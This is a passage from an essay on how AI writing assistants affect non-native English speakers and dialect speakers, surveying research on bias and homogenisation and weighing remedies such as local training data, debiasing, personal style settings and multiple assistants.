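People writing in English as a second language may use AI suggestions precisely because they want to sound like other English writers. An Indian engineer who uses them to ask an American manager for leave might be glad that nobody can tell where she comes from, and she would finish the email sooner. People who object to homogenisation can be patronising if they assume she ought to sound Indian.

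LLMs may also help the careers of people who aren't native English speakers. Euronews (2025) reports on research at Cornell University which found that LLMs helped scientists write more papers, especially those who aren't native speakers. The scientists chose whether to use an LLM, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. The researchers also warned that the flood of papers makes good work harder to pick out. Polished English is a weaker sign of care now that anyone can produce it. Yakura and colleagues say that words people associate with AI may now make a writer look less competent, which could hurt those who most need an LLM's help.

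The kind of AI help matters too. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), non-native speakers wrote messages using new English slang. Native speakers understood the messages better when the writers got an AI explanation of the slang than when they had no help. Having AI rewrite the message brought no significant improvement. An explanation also leaves the choice of words to the writer.

### Which remedies would help?

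Training on more local data would help, since a model can't suggest what is missing from its training data, but it may not be enough. In the tests of different languages, even Cohere's Aya models, which were trained for multilingual use, gave worse answers in Swahili. An autocomplete that shows only the most likely phrase would also hide less common ones, even with better data. For example, better data could make Diwali the first suggestion in India, but that wouldn't help an Indian whose favourite festival is Onam.

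To reduce dialect prejudice, Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but often not when it compared the two versions side by side. Until the training works reliably for comparisons too, employers would be safer not using an LLM to rank people by their writing. The researchers who studied continuations of AAE instead adjusted the model's internal calculations while it was running, which shifted its choices more than instructions or retraining did. This adjustment should be optional, because a speaker of AAE may want standard English in a job application and her own dialect everywhere else.

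Personal style settings would let her choose. Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking users for samples of their writing, and *PersonaMail* (2026) presents an email assistant that learns its user's preferences for different situations. Such a system might keep people writing the way they used to, much as a recommender that serves only their original tastes can keep those tastes from changing. It also requires users to share private messages.

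Offering several distinct options has some experimental support. Kumar and colleagues gave one group two assistants with different roles, for example one that raised counterarguments and one that checked evidence. The group's ideas were about as varied as those of people who wrote alone (0.737 against 0.735), and their essays were still better than unaided ones. However, the difference from the group with one assistant narrowly missed significance, and more people felt overwhelmed or confused. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) instead showed writers what AI models' responses tend to have in common so that they could depart from it. This made texts less alike than ordinary assistance did, though the paper notes that this doesn't necessarily make them more creative.

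Better instructions may be a simpler way to keep writing varied than a second assistant. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays and found that AI made them better but more alike in some respects. With more specific prompts, the same model made the depth of their arguments more varied instead.

An autocomplete tool could also delay its suggestions until the writer has named her festival and added a detail or two, so that they can draw on what she has written. In Agarwal and colleagues' own checks, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. Nobody has tested delaying suggestions this way, and writers would lose some of the time that suggestions save.
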